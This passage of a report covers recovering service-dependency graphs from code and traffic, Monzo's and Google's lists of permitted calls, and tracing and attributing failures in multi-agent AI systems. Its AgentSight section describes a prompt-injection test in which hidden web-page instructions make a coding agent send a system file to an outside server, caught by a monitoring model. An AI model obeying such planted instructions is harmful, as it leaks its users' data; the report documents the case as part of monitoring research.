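Edges are harder to find than components because a tool may have to find the request in the caller's code, find the endpoint in the callee's code and match the two. For messages sent through a queue, it also has to work out the queue's routing rules. RAD, one of the nine tools, found 90 of 132 endpoints but none of the 259 edges in the applications it could analyse. Code2DFD found 178 of the 182 components and reported five false ones, but it missed 65 of the 385 edges.

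### Edge results

Eight of the nine tools look for edges in code. The ninth, microMiner, finds edges by observing the running system, a method outside the study's scope.

| Tool | Real edges in the applications it could analyse | Found | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | 385 | 320 | 27 | 92% | 83% |
| Attack Graph Generator | 324 | 279 | 432 | 39% | 86% |
| MicroDepGraph | 245 | 124 | 2 | 98% | 51% |
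| RAD-source | 385 | 7 | 2 | 78% | 2% |
| Prophet | 385 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 1% |
| RAD | 259 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| ContextMap | 206 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| MicroGraal | 173 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

The paper's text swaps the recall figures for Code2DFD and Attack Graph Generator, but the counts show which is which. On the applications that both tools could analyse, Attack Graph Generator found 86% of the 324 edges. The study's results for the two tools combined imply that Code2DFD found about 267, or 82%. But Code2DFD could analyse all 17 applications. If edges in applications that a tool could not analyse count as missing, Attack Graph Generator's recall falls to 72% and MicroDepGraph's to 32%, while Code2DFD's stays at 83%.

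The three tools that found nothing all appeared to run successfully. MicroGraal worked on Train Ticket, the application its developers had used to test it, but returned empty results for the applications in the study. ContextMap recognises only two ways of calling a service, yet most connections in the test applications use one of them. RAD-source's seven edges could mislead a user more easily than an empty graph, because they might be mistaken for the structure of a very simple system.

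### What combining tools gains and costs

Schneider and colleagues also combined the tools' results in two ways: keeping an edge if either tool reported it, and keeping it only if both did. Where only one tool could analyse an application, they used that tool's results.

| Tools | Rule | Found, out of 385 | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | Alone | 320 | 27 |
| Code2DFD and MicroDepGraph | Either | 331 | 29 |
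| Code2DFD and Attack Graph Generator | Either | 373 | 412 |
| Code2DFD and Attack Graph Generator | Both | 279 | 0 |

The figure of 412 false edges must be slightly too low, because Attack Graph Generator alone reported 432 and the "either" rule keeps them all. The error is too small to affect the comparison.

Adding MicroDepGraph to Code2DFD is worthwhile because it finds 11 more real edges and only two more false ones. Adding Attack Graph Generator under the "either" rule finds 53 more real edges but raises the number of reported edges from 347 to 785, so a reviewer would have to check about eight extra edges for each real one gained.

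That may be worthwhile for an overseer who must not miss a dependency. They could accept the 279 edges that the "both" rule keeps and check the other 506 by hand, of which 94 are real. This is feasible for 17 small applications, but for Meta's graph, which has at least 180,000 edges, the same proportions would leave more than 230,000 edges to check.

### Chains of calls

A missing edge also hides the indirect dependencies that run through it, such as A's dependence on E through C. When only one chain of calls connects two services, a tool has to find every edge in the chain to reveal the dependency.

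If a tool finds each edge with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds a whole chain of *k* edges with probability *r*^*k*. With Code2DFD's recall of 0.83, the result for a chain of four is

0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.47.

The tool would thus find about five in six edges but fewer than half of the four-edge chains.

| Method | Edge recall | Chain of two | Chain of four | Chain of eight |
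|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD alone | 83% | 69% | 47% | 23% |
| With Attack Graph Generator, either | 97% | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| With Attack Graph Generator, both | 72% | 52% | 27% | 7% |

To find 95% of four-edge chains, a tool would need an edge recall of about 98.7%.

The "either" rule does well in this table, but only 48% of the edges it keeps are real. If its false edges were spread evenly, a random four-edge chain in the combined graph would be entirely real only about 5% of the time. An engineer tracing a failure through the graph would follow many routes that do not exist.

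A tool's errors tend to be concentrated in certain applications. When Schneider and Scandariato first tested Code2DFD on the 17 applications, its edge recall ranged from 59% in one application to 100% in three others. In another application, it missed 12 of 34 edges and reported 17 false ones, because it reversed the direction of several edges and its module for ZooKeeper, a coordination program, was faulty.

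Missed edges are clustered in some applications, which raises the average chance of finding a complete chain. If errors are independent within each application, a chain of four edges has a 12% chance of being found in the application with 59% recall and is certain to be found in the three with 100% recall. The average across all 17 applications, weighted by number of edges, is about 57%. But an overseer usually has one system to examine and does not know whether it is easy or difficult to analyze.

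### Whether near-perfect recovery is within reach

Schneider and colleagues believe that existing techniques could give "almost-perfect" results. They examined everything the tools had missed and concluded that the tools' methods could in principle detect all of it. They mostly blame the misses on unfinished software and propose a more mature version of Code2DFD that also uses the techniques of RAD and RAD-source.

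The combined results support their view on recall, since Code2DFD and Attack Graph Generator together found all but 12 of the 385 edges. Precision is less certain, because nobody has yet shown that a tool could remove the hundreds of false edges and keep the real ones.

Code2DFD's score does not seem to result from tuning to the test applications. Schneider and Scandariato had used seven of the 17 applications while developing it, but in their test its edge recall was 84% on the other ten and 83% on those seven. They also co-wrote the later comparison, so they helped evaluate their own tool against their own answer key. To limit bias, the team had its method peer-reviewed before the study began, and two authors counted the results independently.

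The results may not carry over to a large company's system. Schneider and Scandariato left out applications too big to map by hand, including Train Ticket, which has more than 40 services and over 300,000 lines of code. They expect that size alone would not change the error rate, but large deployments also tend to mix more languages and libraries. *Network Centrality as a New Perspective on Microservice Architecture* (2025), which used Code2DFD to measure the structure of applications, notes that the tool works only on Java projects built with Spring Boot.

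They also left out two applications because each used a technology that no other application used. Such exceptions are probably harder for a tool to handle, and someone who oversees a real system cannot leave them out.

Because the researchers drew the answer key from code and documentation, it may lack calls whose destination is not visible in either. For example, if a service looks up its callee's address in a database at runtime, both the researchers and the tool may miss the edge, and this would not lower the tool's measured recall.

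A company with strict conventions might do better than these results suggest, because it could write a tool for its own way of making calls. The British bank Monzo, for instance, used static analysis to help draw up its lists of permitted calls.

### Several languages and repositories

Newer work tries to remove the restriction to one framework. *Distributed Architecture Reconstruction of Polyglot and Multi-Repository Microservice Projects* (2026) describes two earlier methods that build a dependency graph entirely from code, both designed only for Java Spring. ModARO, the tool by Manglaras and colleagues, divides the analysis into small modules that engineers can write for any technology and reuse across projects. It works as follows:

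1. One module reads a deployment file and records each service's name and the folder that holds its code.
2. Modules that need a folder can now run. One of them might search the code for outgoing requests.
3. Each new piece of information may allow further modules to run, and the process continues until none has anything left to add.

ModARO can do this separately in each repository and merge the results when engineers bring the services together for release. It can then match a request in one repository to an endpoint in another. Manglaras and colleagues used ModARO on ten open-source projects and asked eight practitioners to compare it with an existing tool, ReSSA. The practitioners found ModARO more useful and easier to use, but their opinions are not evidence of high recall.

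Hybrid methods avoid the matching problem by taking some information about the services from code and the calls from a running system. However, they miss rare calls, as do methods that use only a running system. According to *Distributed Architecture Reconstruction of Polyglot and Multi-Repository Microservice Projects*, most research uses one of these two approaches.

A better hybrid would look for calls in both the code and the traffic, and label each edge with where it was found. An edge found only in the code could be a fallback that has not run yet, abandoned code or a mistake by the tool. An edge found only in the traffic would be one the static analysis had missed, and engineers could use such cases to improve the analysis.

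### Recovery with language models

Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis*, combine static analysis with a language model. Their system, NEO, looks for flaws that let users do things they have no permission to do. Finding them often requires following data from one service to another:

1. NEO uses CodeQL, a program for searching code, to find the outgoing calls in each service, including messages sent through queues such as Kafka.
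2. It works backwards from each call to the fixed text that identifies the destination, such as a web address or the name of a queue.
3. It matches that text to the service that receives requests there and joins the two halves of the data's path.
4. The language model decides which operations are sensitive, which searches to run next and whether a permission check protects each operation.

In NEO, as in Backstitch at TikTok, conventional software limits how the model works with the code. NEO found 39 of 42 flaws when the model was limited to a small set of prepared searches, but only two when the model had to write its own CodeQL queries, most of which contained syntax errors. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and a current model would probably make fewer syntax errors.

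Li and colleagues ran NEO on 25 applications in seven languages, with 6.2 million lines of code in total. The applications included Train Ticket, which had been too big for the comparison of static tools. On four applications with 20 verified flaws, NEO found 17 and gave four false alarms. NEO itself had discovered two of the 20, so its recall on the flaws already known was 15 out of 18, or 83%. The match with Code2DFD's 83% is a coincidence, because NEO's figure counts security flaws and Code2DFD's counts edges.

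A smaller check gives better evidence of how well NEO finds connections. Li and colleagues worked out by hand the correct results for 20 of the 132 searches that NEO had made in PiggyMetrics. The ten searches for names or patterns in the code were all correct. Of the ten that followed data or function calls within a service, five missed some results and seven returned incorrect ones. These errors came from the static analysis, so a better language model alone would not remove them.

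*ArchAgent* (2026) also combines the two techniques to draw diagrams of large projects spread over several repositories. It reports that dependency information improved the results, which suggests that a language model still benefits from a separate tool that finds dependencies.

Language models can also propose edges without seeing any code. *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026) gave a model written requirements and compared the connections it proposed with those in reference designs. Precision was 48% and recall was 84% without worked examples, rising to 72% and 95% with them. The model mainly erred by connecting too many services, most noticeably in PetClinic, a public demonstration application also among the 17 in the static comparison.

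The model's 95% recall is higher than Code2DFD's, but the model was predicting a sensible design, not recovering an existing system. It may also have been trained on public applications such as PetClinic. Requirements could help an engineer notice that an expected connection is missing from a recovered graph, but they are little help in finding connections that nobody planned, such as a call from a receipt printer to a database of medical records. An overseer would most want to find these unplanned connections.

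## Monzo's and Google's lists of permitted calls

An operator can also block unplanned connections. Someone lists which services may call which, and the network or the services' shared software refuses every other call, so every call that works is on the list. In the five-service example, the list would need to include B's fallback call, B→E. If the developers forgot it, B would fail the first time it needed E, and somebody would probably notice. A map drawn from traffic could lack the same edge for years without anyone noticing.

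Monzo drew up such a list for its whole system in 2019. Engineers at Google had described a similar method a year earlier.

### How Monzo drafted its list

In *We built network isolation for 1,500 services to make Monzo more secure*, a November 2019 post, Monzo explains that its security team wanted the bank's platform to stay safe even if malicious code was running on it. For instance, the service that handles pictures for customers' savings pots should not be able to reach a service that moves money. At the time, any of the 1,500 services could call any other. According to a follow-up post, *Controlling outbound traffic from Kubernetes*, the team did not know which services called which.

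The team started with the ledger, which holds customers' balances. They wrote rpcmap, a tool that reads code in Go, Monzo's main programming language, and looks for anything that resembles a call to another service. After checking the tool's list of callers by hand, they set up Kubernetes, which runs the services, to reject calls to the ledger from anything not on the list.

Monzo chose to read code because tests and live traffic would both have missed some calls. Jack Kleeman, a Monzo engineer, told InfoQ (2019) that the bank did not have tests for every path through its code, and that "just because something is rarely called doesn't mean it's never called". A bank may have processes that run once a year.

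The trial showed that the ledger was the wrong place to keep the list. If the ledger's owners added a permission for the emoji service, then found a bug and went back to a version from before the addition, the permission would disappear and the emoji service's calls would start to fail. Monzo therefore moved each permission into a small *rule file* stored with the calling service's code.

### Trying the rules before enforcing them

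Monzo then extended the rules to all 1,500 services in stages:

1. The team used rpcmap to generate rule files for every service. From then on, an automated check required engineers to keep the files up to date before their code could go in.
2. In a test environment identical to the live platform, the team added a final "dry run" rule. It caught any traffic that the other rules would have refused, recorded it and let it through.
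3. The records exposed calls that rpcmap had missed. Engineers fixed most of these by adding a comment to the code that named the service being called. They wrote the rules by hand for the few services that were not in Go. Within a couple of days no refusals remained, and the team turned on blocking in the test environment.
4. On the live platform, the team first only counted the traffic that the rules would have refused, because recording it in full could have flooded the logs if a rule was badly wrong. They then turned on the records and fixed the remaining gaps until the count reached zero.
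5. They left blocking off for another month, with alerts for any violation.

The resulting list contained more than 9,300 permitted pairs, about 0.4% of the 2.2 million possible. On average, a service could now call six others. Monzo does not report how many calls rpcmap missed, so its recall is unknown.

A month is short for the yearly processes that Kleeman mentioned, because a job that runs on one day a year has about an 8% chance of running in any given month. If rpcmap had missed a call in such a job, the dry run would probably have missed it too, and the call would have failed when the job next ran. An engineer can find and fix a refused call more easily than a gap in a map, but the failure could still be serious for a bank.

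Monzo later enforced the rules. *How we secure Monzo's banking platform* (Monzo, 2022) reports that a new service cannot call other services, use a database or reach the internet without explicit access.

### How an engineer adds a call

Suppose that the emoji service needs to call the ledger for the first time. In the 2019 design, its engineer does the following:

1. The engineer writes the call and uploads the code. An automated check runs rpcmap, which finds the call but no matching rule file.
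2. The engineer adds a file called `service.ledger.rule` to the emoji service's folder.
3. A colleague reviews the change. The ledger's owners can ask to review every file with that name, even in other teams' folders.
4. When the emoji service is next released, the deployment software turns the file into a label on the service. The network accepts calls to the ledger from any service with that label.

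An investigator can search for files with that name to find the ledger's callers. Monzo writes that "we know that the list of callers of the ledger is exhaustive", but this was slightly premature, because blocking was still off on the live platform when the post appeared. The search can also miss monitoring services. They call almost everything, so Monzo admits them through rules for whole groups of services instead of a file for each pair, and a complete list has to include those rules.

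By March 2022, the deployment software derived the permitted paths from each service's approved code. This saves engineers work, but it also means that any call that passes code review is permitted automatically. The code reviewer therefore has to catch inappropriate calls, and the post does not mention a separate review of each new pair of services.

Monzo also applied the method to internet traffic. Its first rules specified only a port, so a service that could use the standard port for secure web traffic could reach any website. Monzo admits that this "isn't a very tight control". It then built a separate gateway for each outside domain and used the same kind of label to control which services could use each gateway. The number of services at Monzo has since doubled. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that the bank now has over 3,000, all built from standard templates.

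### Google's case for controlling dependencies

Esparrachiari, Reilly and Rentz drew on their work at Google in *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* (2018). They write that the staff of a company with more than 100 microservices are unlikely to be able to draw its dependency diagram correctly, and could not guarantee that their decisions would avoid dependency cycles, in which services depend on one another in a loop. The figure of 100 is a judgement from experience. The support requests at Netflix are consistent with it, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking engineers at companies of different sizes to draw the diagram and scoring the results.

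Esparrachiari and colleagues distinguish *tracking* dependencies (recording calls and studying them later) from *controlling* them (preventing unwanted calls). They argue for control mainly because even fast monitoring can show a new dependency only after a service has started using it. By then the dependency may already have caused an outage, and removing it from a live system takes far more work than avoiding it during development.

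They also argue that the calling service should hold the list, as Monzo later concluded for different reasons. If C calls E, a failure in E harms C, but a failure in C hardly affects E. C's owners therefore have more reason to check the dependency, and they control the code that creates it.

Monzo relied on reading code, whereas Google checked calls as they happened. Esparrachiari and colleagues consider the presence of code a poor guide to what a program depends on, because the same program can call different services under different configurations. Almost everything at Google used the same software for remote calls, so the company could add the check there. When a program starts, it loads a list of the calls it may make, and the software compares every outgoing call with that list.

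| | Monzo | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Containing intruders | Preventing outages |
| Basis for the first list | Code | Past calls, with rare ones added by hand |
| What an entry permits | One service may call another | A program may make calls with a given name |
| Where the check takes place | In the network | In the caller's own software |
| An unlisted call on the live system | Refused | Usually reported but allowed |

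The last row shows an important limit on Google's method. Service owners choose whether to refuse unlisted calls, and most refuse them only in test environments. A call missing from the list can therefore still work on the live system, although monitoring will report it when it happens. If the list is corrupted, the program ignores it and runs without any check. These choices make sense when the aim is to keep services running, but they are unsuitable for an overseer who needs a guarantee.

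### Dependency cycles

Esparrachiari and colleagues illustrate a dependency cycle with a customer in a coffee shop. To use the Wi-Fi, she has to log in through another company's website, which she cannot reach without the Wi-Fi. They give three similar examples from computer systems:

- A faulty network device takes the network down, and engineers need the network to reach the device and repair it.
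- A job scheduler, which decides where programs run, keeps its records in a storage system. The storage system needs the scheduler to assign it machines. If both stop, neither can start first.
- The system that stores a company's source code fails, and its own code and instructions are stored inside it.

A list of permitted calls does not prevent cycles, because each call in a cycle can be reasonable on its own. In the five-service example with B→E included, D and E depend on nothing, so engineers can start them first, then B and C, then A. If a developer then gets permission for D to read its settings from A, E and B can still start, but A, C and D cannot, because A needs C, C needs D, and D needs A. The reviewer who approved D→A may not have known about the other two calls.

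The list is machine-readable, so a program can search it for cycles before a new call goes live. Google also arranged services in layers and let each service depend only on its own layer or those below. This resembles Uber's design, but Google's layers also give the order for restarting the system. Services in the bottom layer start from local files, which Google calls the "backpack". Sublayers prevent cycles within a layer.

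A recent incident at Meta closely resembles the scheduler example. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that depended on a storage system called Zelos. Meta had intended a separate, higher-level scheduler to manage Zelos, but one group of Zelos servers had ended up under the ordinary scheduler. When a faulty update made the ordinary scheduler stop the programs it was running, it stopped those servers too and so disabled itself. Engineers could not undo the update in the normal way, because that also required the scheduler. They redirected users to other data centres and restarted the scheduler with an emergency tool. Meta already had software to check for such reversed dependencies, but it had not prevented this one.

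Meta tolerates many dependency cycles because removing them would be expensive. *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale*, written by Meta engineers for @Scale in 2024, describes the company's infrastructure as "riddled with circular dependencies". If an essential function is part of a cycle, Meta's policy requires a tested way to restart it without the cycle.

To test these restarts, Meta uses a tool called BellJar. In a test environment, BellJar cuts a service off from everything except the dependencies its owners list as permitted, then checks whether the service can start. Meta (2022) reports that this reveals new dependencies "on systems we didn't even know existed". The resulting graph of what services need for recovery differs from the graph Meta gets from traces.

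### Permitted calls that never happen

A list of permitted calls can include calls that do not occur. If the list for the five services contains the five edges that the code permits, it has 100% recall for Tuesday's calls but 80% precision, because B→E did not occur. In a larger system, many permissions may be left over from features that no longer exist.

Kleeman's point about yearly processes is a good reply for calls that the bank still needs. An overseer can also learn from an unused permission that the system will let the call through. Monzo's later practice of deriving permissions from current code should help with leftover permissions, since deleting a call from the code would remove its permission at the next release. Calls in code that never runs would keep their permissions, but engineers could find them by comparing the list with a few months of traffic.

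### Permissions that are too broad

Monzo's network rules permit one service to call another, but most services offer several operations. In 2022 the bank had about 6,000 operations across 2,000 services, an average of about three per service. A service that needs only to read an account's details might therefore also be able to call an operation that changes them, unless the receiving service makes its own checks.

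Monzo has defended broad permissions in a related case, where engineers sometimes call services directly. Its *Humans who can RPC* (2022) describes five simple settings that control who may use each operation. Monzo accepts that these give some people more access than they need, but argues that if rules are too detailed, people will grant excessive access anyway to avoid the trouble. This argument is reasonable for permissions that people choose by hand, but weaker for calls between services, because software can work out much of the detail. Google's lists, for example, name individual calls.

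Even a detailed list can be too permissive if it considers each call separately. *eMicro* (Putra, Bajaber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose front end regularly fetches temporary credentials for its own use but should never fetch them on behalf of a request from the public. Both cases produce the same call between the same two services, so a rule about pairs of services has to permit both or neither.

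The remedy is to make permission depend on the path a request has taken. Putra and colleagues' system attaches a short label to each request representing its path so far, and each service checks the label before accepting the call. In their tests it blocked every attack and added less than 10 microseconds per request. But administrators have to specify the legitimate paths, which requires knowing more about the system than listing permitted pairs does. *SafeTree* (2025) proposes rules that cover the whole tree of calls a request sets off, and notes that such rules are hard to write and enforce.

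### Influence through shared queues and databases

Services that share a database or a queue can pass data to each other even if neither is permitted to call the other, as in Krasnovsky's web shop. If ten services may write to a database and ten others may read from it, those 20 permissions allow data to pass between 100 pairs of services. This matters at Monzo, which uses Cassandra as its main database and Kafka for messages.

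Monzo prevents most sharing by letting each service, by default, reach only the stored data and secrets filed under its own name. If the emoji service needs data that belongs to the ledger, it has to call the ledger, which requires permission. The list of permitted calls therefore includes a dependency that shared storage would have hidden. This works less well for queues, because they exist to carry messages between services. Monzo has access rules for all shared resources on its private network, but the Kafka rules would show how services can influence one another only if they specified which services may write to each queue and which may read from it.

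Sharing a database can also cause harm when no data passes between the services. Klein and Klein (2024), in *Hunting for Risky Dependencies*, describe an outage at Google Maps. When a business owner edits a listing, the change waits in a queue until a moderation system checks it. The queue was supposed to protect business owners from faults in the moderation system, but the queue and the moderation system used the same database. When it became overloaded, 1% of businesses could not edit their listings and 12% could not create new ones. A list of permitted calls could have shown that both used the database, but someone would still have had to recognise the risk.

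Google divides services into groups with clear boundaries and looks for dependencies that cross them. Klein and Klein did this with traces that record where each request began. They found about 30 services in other parts of Google that relied on systems meant only for use within Maps. One was the payments app Google Pay. Its transaction history depended on a data store whose owners did not know Google Pay was using it. Klein and Klein found these dependencies several years after Esparrachiari and colleagues described Google's controls, so the controls had not stopped every unwanted dependency. Like TikTok's traces, the ones Klein and Klein used can lose a request's origin when work passes through a queue.

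### The cost to developers

Every new call at Monzo needs a permission, and a mistake can break a working feature. Monzo says automation handles most of the work of managing these permissions. In 2022 it wrote that the rules caused "no more security overhead" than in 2019, although it had added more than 500 services. This is the company's own judgement, and it gives no figures for how much time engineers spend on the rules or how often a missing permission causes a fault.

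Meta's experience suggests that having no rules can also cause problems. For years its policy was "take any dependency you want", which helped teams release features quickly. By 2024, dependency problems were among the four most common triggers of severe outages, and these outages took twice as long to bring under control as others. These figures do not prove that permission lists would have saved Meta time overall, since tracing also helped it shorten outages.

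Permission checks can create new dependencies too. Esparrachiari and colleagues consider a separate permission service, which other services would ask before making a new connection. They point out that the extra requests would take time and that the other services would depend on the permission service. Using BellJar, Meta found that authorisation checks had made some emergency tools depend on the main website's servers, which might be down in an emergency. Monzo avoided a similar problem with the service that gives engineers temporary administrator access (Monzo, 2023). That service does not use the bank's normal store for secrets, because an administrator of the store could otherwise have bypassed the approval process.

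The small amount of work Monzo reports also depends on its services being similar. Most use one language and the same libraries, so one tool can read nearly all the code. Google likewise needed only one piece of calling software to check most calls. A company with many languages and ways of making calls could still enforce rules in the network, but it would have to write far more of them by hand.

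## What is known about which AI agents call which

A list of permitted calls suits ordinary services because developers write every call in advance. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as using a tool or passing work to another agent. Developers decide which tools and agents are available, but the model decides during each task which to use. An agent's code therefore gives only the permitted graph, and two identical requests can lead to different calls. Calls between ordinary services vary too, but they follow rules in the code, such as the one behind B's fallback call to E in the five-service example, while an agent's code may contain no such rule.

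Agents also often write to one another in ordinary language. An agent might receive a paragraph that mixes facts, guesses and instructions, rather than an order number in a field reserved for order numbers, as a service might.

### A refund handled by three agents and two tools

Suppose a shop handles complaints with a coordinator, a records agent and a refunds agent. The tools are an order lookup and a payment system.

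1. A customer writes that a parcel due on 10 March came late, and asks for £80 back. The coordinator receives the message.
2. The coordinator asks the records agent when the parcel arrived.
3. The records agent uses the order lookup, which returns "delivered 05/03", meaning 5 March.
4. The records agent misreads this as 3 May and replies that the parcel was nearly eight weeks late.
5. The coordinator asks the refunds agent to settle the claim, and the refunds agent uses the payment system to send £80.

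| Edge | The code permits it | It occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator→records agent | yes | yes |
| Coordinator→refunds agent | yes | yes |
| Records agent→order lookup | yes | yes |
| Refunds agent→payment system | yes | yes |
| Refunds agent→order lookup | yes | no |

A trace of this request can contain all four calls, with their times, and mark each one as successful. If the shop records only names, times and outcomes, the trace contains neither the date nor the records agent's reply, so an investigator would know which agent called which but would not find the mistake. Recording the text of the messages would reveal the mistake, but not why the refunds agent never checked the date, because a call that the model did not make leaves no record.

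### Recovering the permitted graph from code

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, a library that supplies the common parts. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads code written for five such frameworks. Ordinary static analysis tools look for calls, so they can miss a link when the developer only lists the agents that another agent can hand work to. AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs, finds the agent or tool that each name refers to, and adds the edges to the graph. It also adds a path from one agent to another when the first writes to a shared memory that the second reads.

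Wang, Hou and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two earlier tools on 60 public projects:

| Tool | Projects analysed | Agents reported | Median nodes per project | Median edges per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 738 | 17 | 28 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 284 | 4 | 0 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 149 | 2.5 | 2 |

These are counts of what each tool reported, so they do not measure precision or recall. AgentFlow's totals are higher partly because it counts more kinds of node, such as memories and approval rules. But AgentFlow and Agent-Wiz analysed nearly the same projects, and their agent counts differ by a factor of 2.6. Unless they define an agent differently, one tool misses many agents or the other reports many false ones.

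AgentFlow deliberately includes every call that the framework would allow. In the refund example, it would report all five edges in the table but could not predict which four would occur. It also does not cover finished products such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, or agents that people build without writing code.

### Recording the calls that occur

OpenTelemetry has added tracing conventions for generative AI that give developers standard names for what they record. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* explains that under these conventions, each use of an agent, language model or tool becomes a span. The refund request would produce three agent spans, two tool spans and one span for each model call.

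OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is unfinished and has the status "Development". According to Greptime (2026), which sells monitoring software, releases up to May 2026 added names for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and began requiring the tool's name in each tool span. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Until the names are final, two products may record the same call differently.

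Agents can also lose a request's identifier, as TikTok's services do. The ITOps paper describes a system of five agents that each write their own log. The agents do not pass the trace's identifier along with their messages, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to the next. *Soei* (2026) describes coding agents' session logs as incomplete and specific to each vendor, in formats that change without notice.

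Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that records messages between agents and the agents' calls to tools and models. They tried it on a small demonstration and one real software-development system.

All these methods need instrumentation. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, instead observe agents from the operating system with eBPF, the facility that Netflix uses for its flow logs. AgentSight works as follows:

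1. It reads the text that an agent exchanges with its language model, at the point where the machine's encryption software holds that text unencrypted.
2. It records the programs that the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes.
3. It links an action to a reply from the model if a program descended from the agent performed the action, if the action followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if both contain the same file name, address or command.
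4. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. A trace from the agent's own framework might show only that a tool had run a script successfully. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, and the second model flagged it as an attack. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three coding tasks.

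AgentSight observes at the system level and has to run on the agent's machine, so a company cannot use it on an agent that another company hosts. If the three refund agents all ran inside one program, the coordinator could hand over work without starting another program or opening a connection, and AgentSight would have to infer the edge from the text of the agents' model calls.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on individual cases, including a team of six coding agents, but did not measure the share of calls it captured. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists many other tools for tracing agents, but no published study appears to have measured what share of calls any of them captures on a deployed system. To adapt the test that Trivedi and Pranava ran on 20 services with a known graph, researchers would need an independent record of the calls in each run, because agents' calls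 vary between runs.

### Whether organisations can list their agents

The best public list of AI agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers products. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, based on public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries.

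Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, so a single method of recording tool calls could cover many of them. Only six support Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. Ten of the 30 give users detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning. For many of the business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

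Outsiders also have trouble recognising agents. Only seven products publish stable identifying details that a website can check, and six identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A website may therefore log an agent's visit without recording that the visitor was an agent.

The index does not show whether a company can list the agents its own staff use. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed organisations about this, but Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned another of the Alliance's surveys. Survey respondents also cannot count agents they do not know about. A better study would search a sample of companies' machines and accounts for agents and compare the results with each company's own list. No independent study of this kind seems to exist.

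Finding the agents would also be difficult. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that ordinary software inventories miss agents that have no installer, and do not show whether anyone uses those they find. Microsoft's security software instead looks for running agents and counts each "combination of a user, a device, and an agent type" as one agent. Someone who runs the same coding agent on two laptops therefore has two agents, however many sub-agents each one starts. The total depends on what counts as one item, as it does for Meta's model-hosting platform.

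Even a complete list of agents would not include everything that depends on them. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google used the term *undeclared consumers* for programs that use a machine-learning model's output without the model owners' knowledge. If the records agent saved its note about the late parcel to the customer's file, a program that scores delivery companies might read it months later. The shop's trace of the refund would not show that the program had read the note.

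### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

Researchers have measured how well language models can tell from the record of a failed task which agent caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) began this work in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* with Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an action a *decisive error* if correcting it, and letting later steps proceed from the correction, would make the task succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. In the refund example, the cause is the records agent's misreading in step 4, because the refunds agent could also have prevented the payment, but only later.

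Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tried several ways of giving the records to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole record at once (53.5% correct), and best at finding the exact step when it went through the record one step at a time (14.2% correct). Random guesses would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the model helped with naming the agent but hardly at all with finding the step.

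Existing methods do better with newer models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, ran five of them on Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they found the exact step in 30% to 36% of cases. Finding the step is still harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for the step with every method it tested.

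Two of the larger benchmarks from 2026 use failures that arose naturally:

| Benchmark | Failures | Agent or role correct | Exact step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, whose records include both what each agent received and what it wrote. Who&When records only what each agent wrote, and Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. When they removed the inputs and the system descriptions from TraceElephant, accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

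LongRCA Bench has much longer records, with an average of 156 steps. Its 51.1% for identifying the responsible role is only 10.8 points above the 40.3% that would come from always naming the role most often at fault in each of the five sources of failures. People also find these records hard. Two annotators labelling the same failure agreed on the role in 66.1% of cases and on the exact step in 40.3%. Experts then reviewed the disagreements and discarded cases they could not settle.

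Some disagreement comes from different definitions of responsibility. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable. If the refunds agent's job included checking the delivery date, they would blame the refunds agent for missing the error, whereas Zhang, Yin and colleagues would blame the records agent for making it. Both answers can be useful to someone repairing the system, but a score on one benchmark does not carry over to the other.

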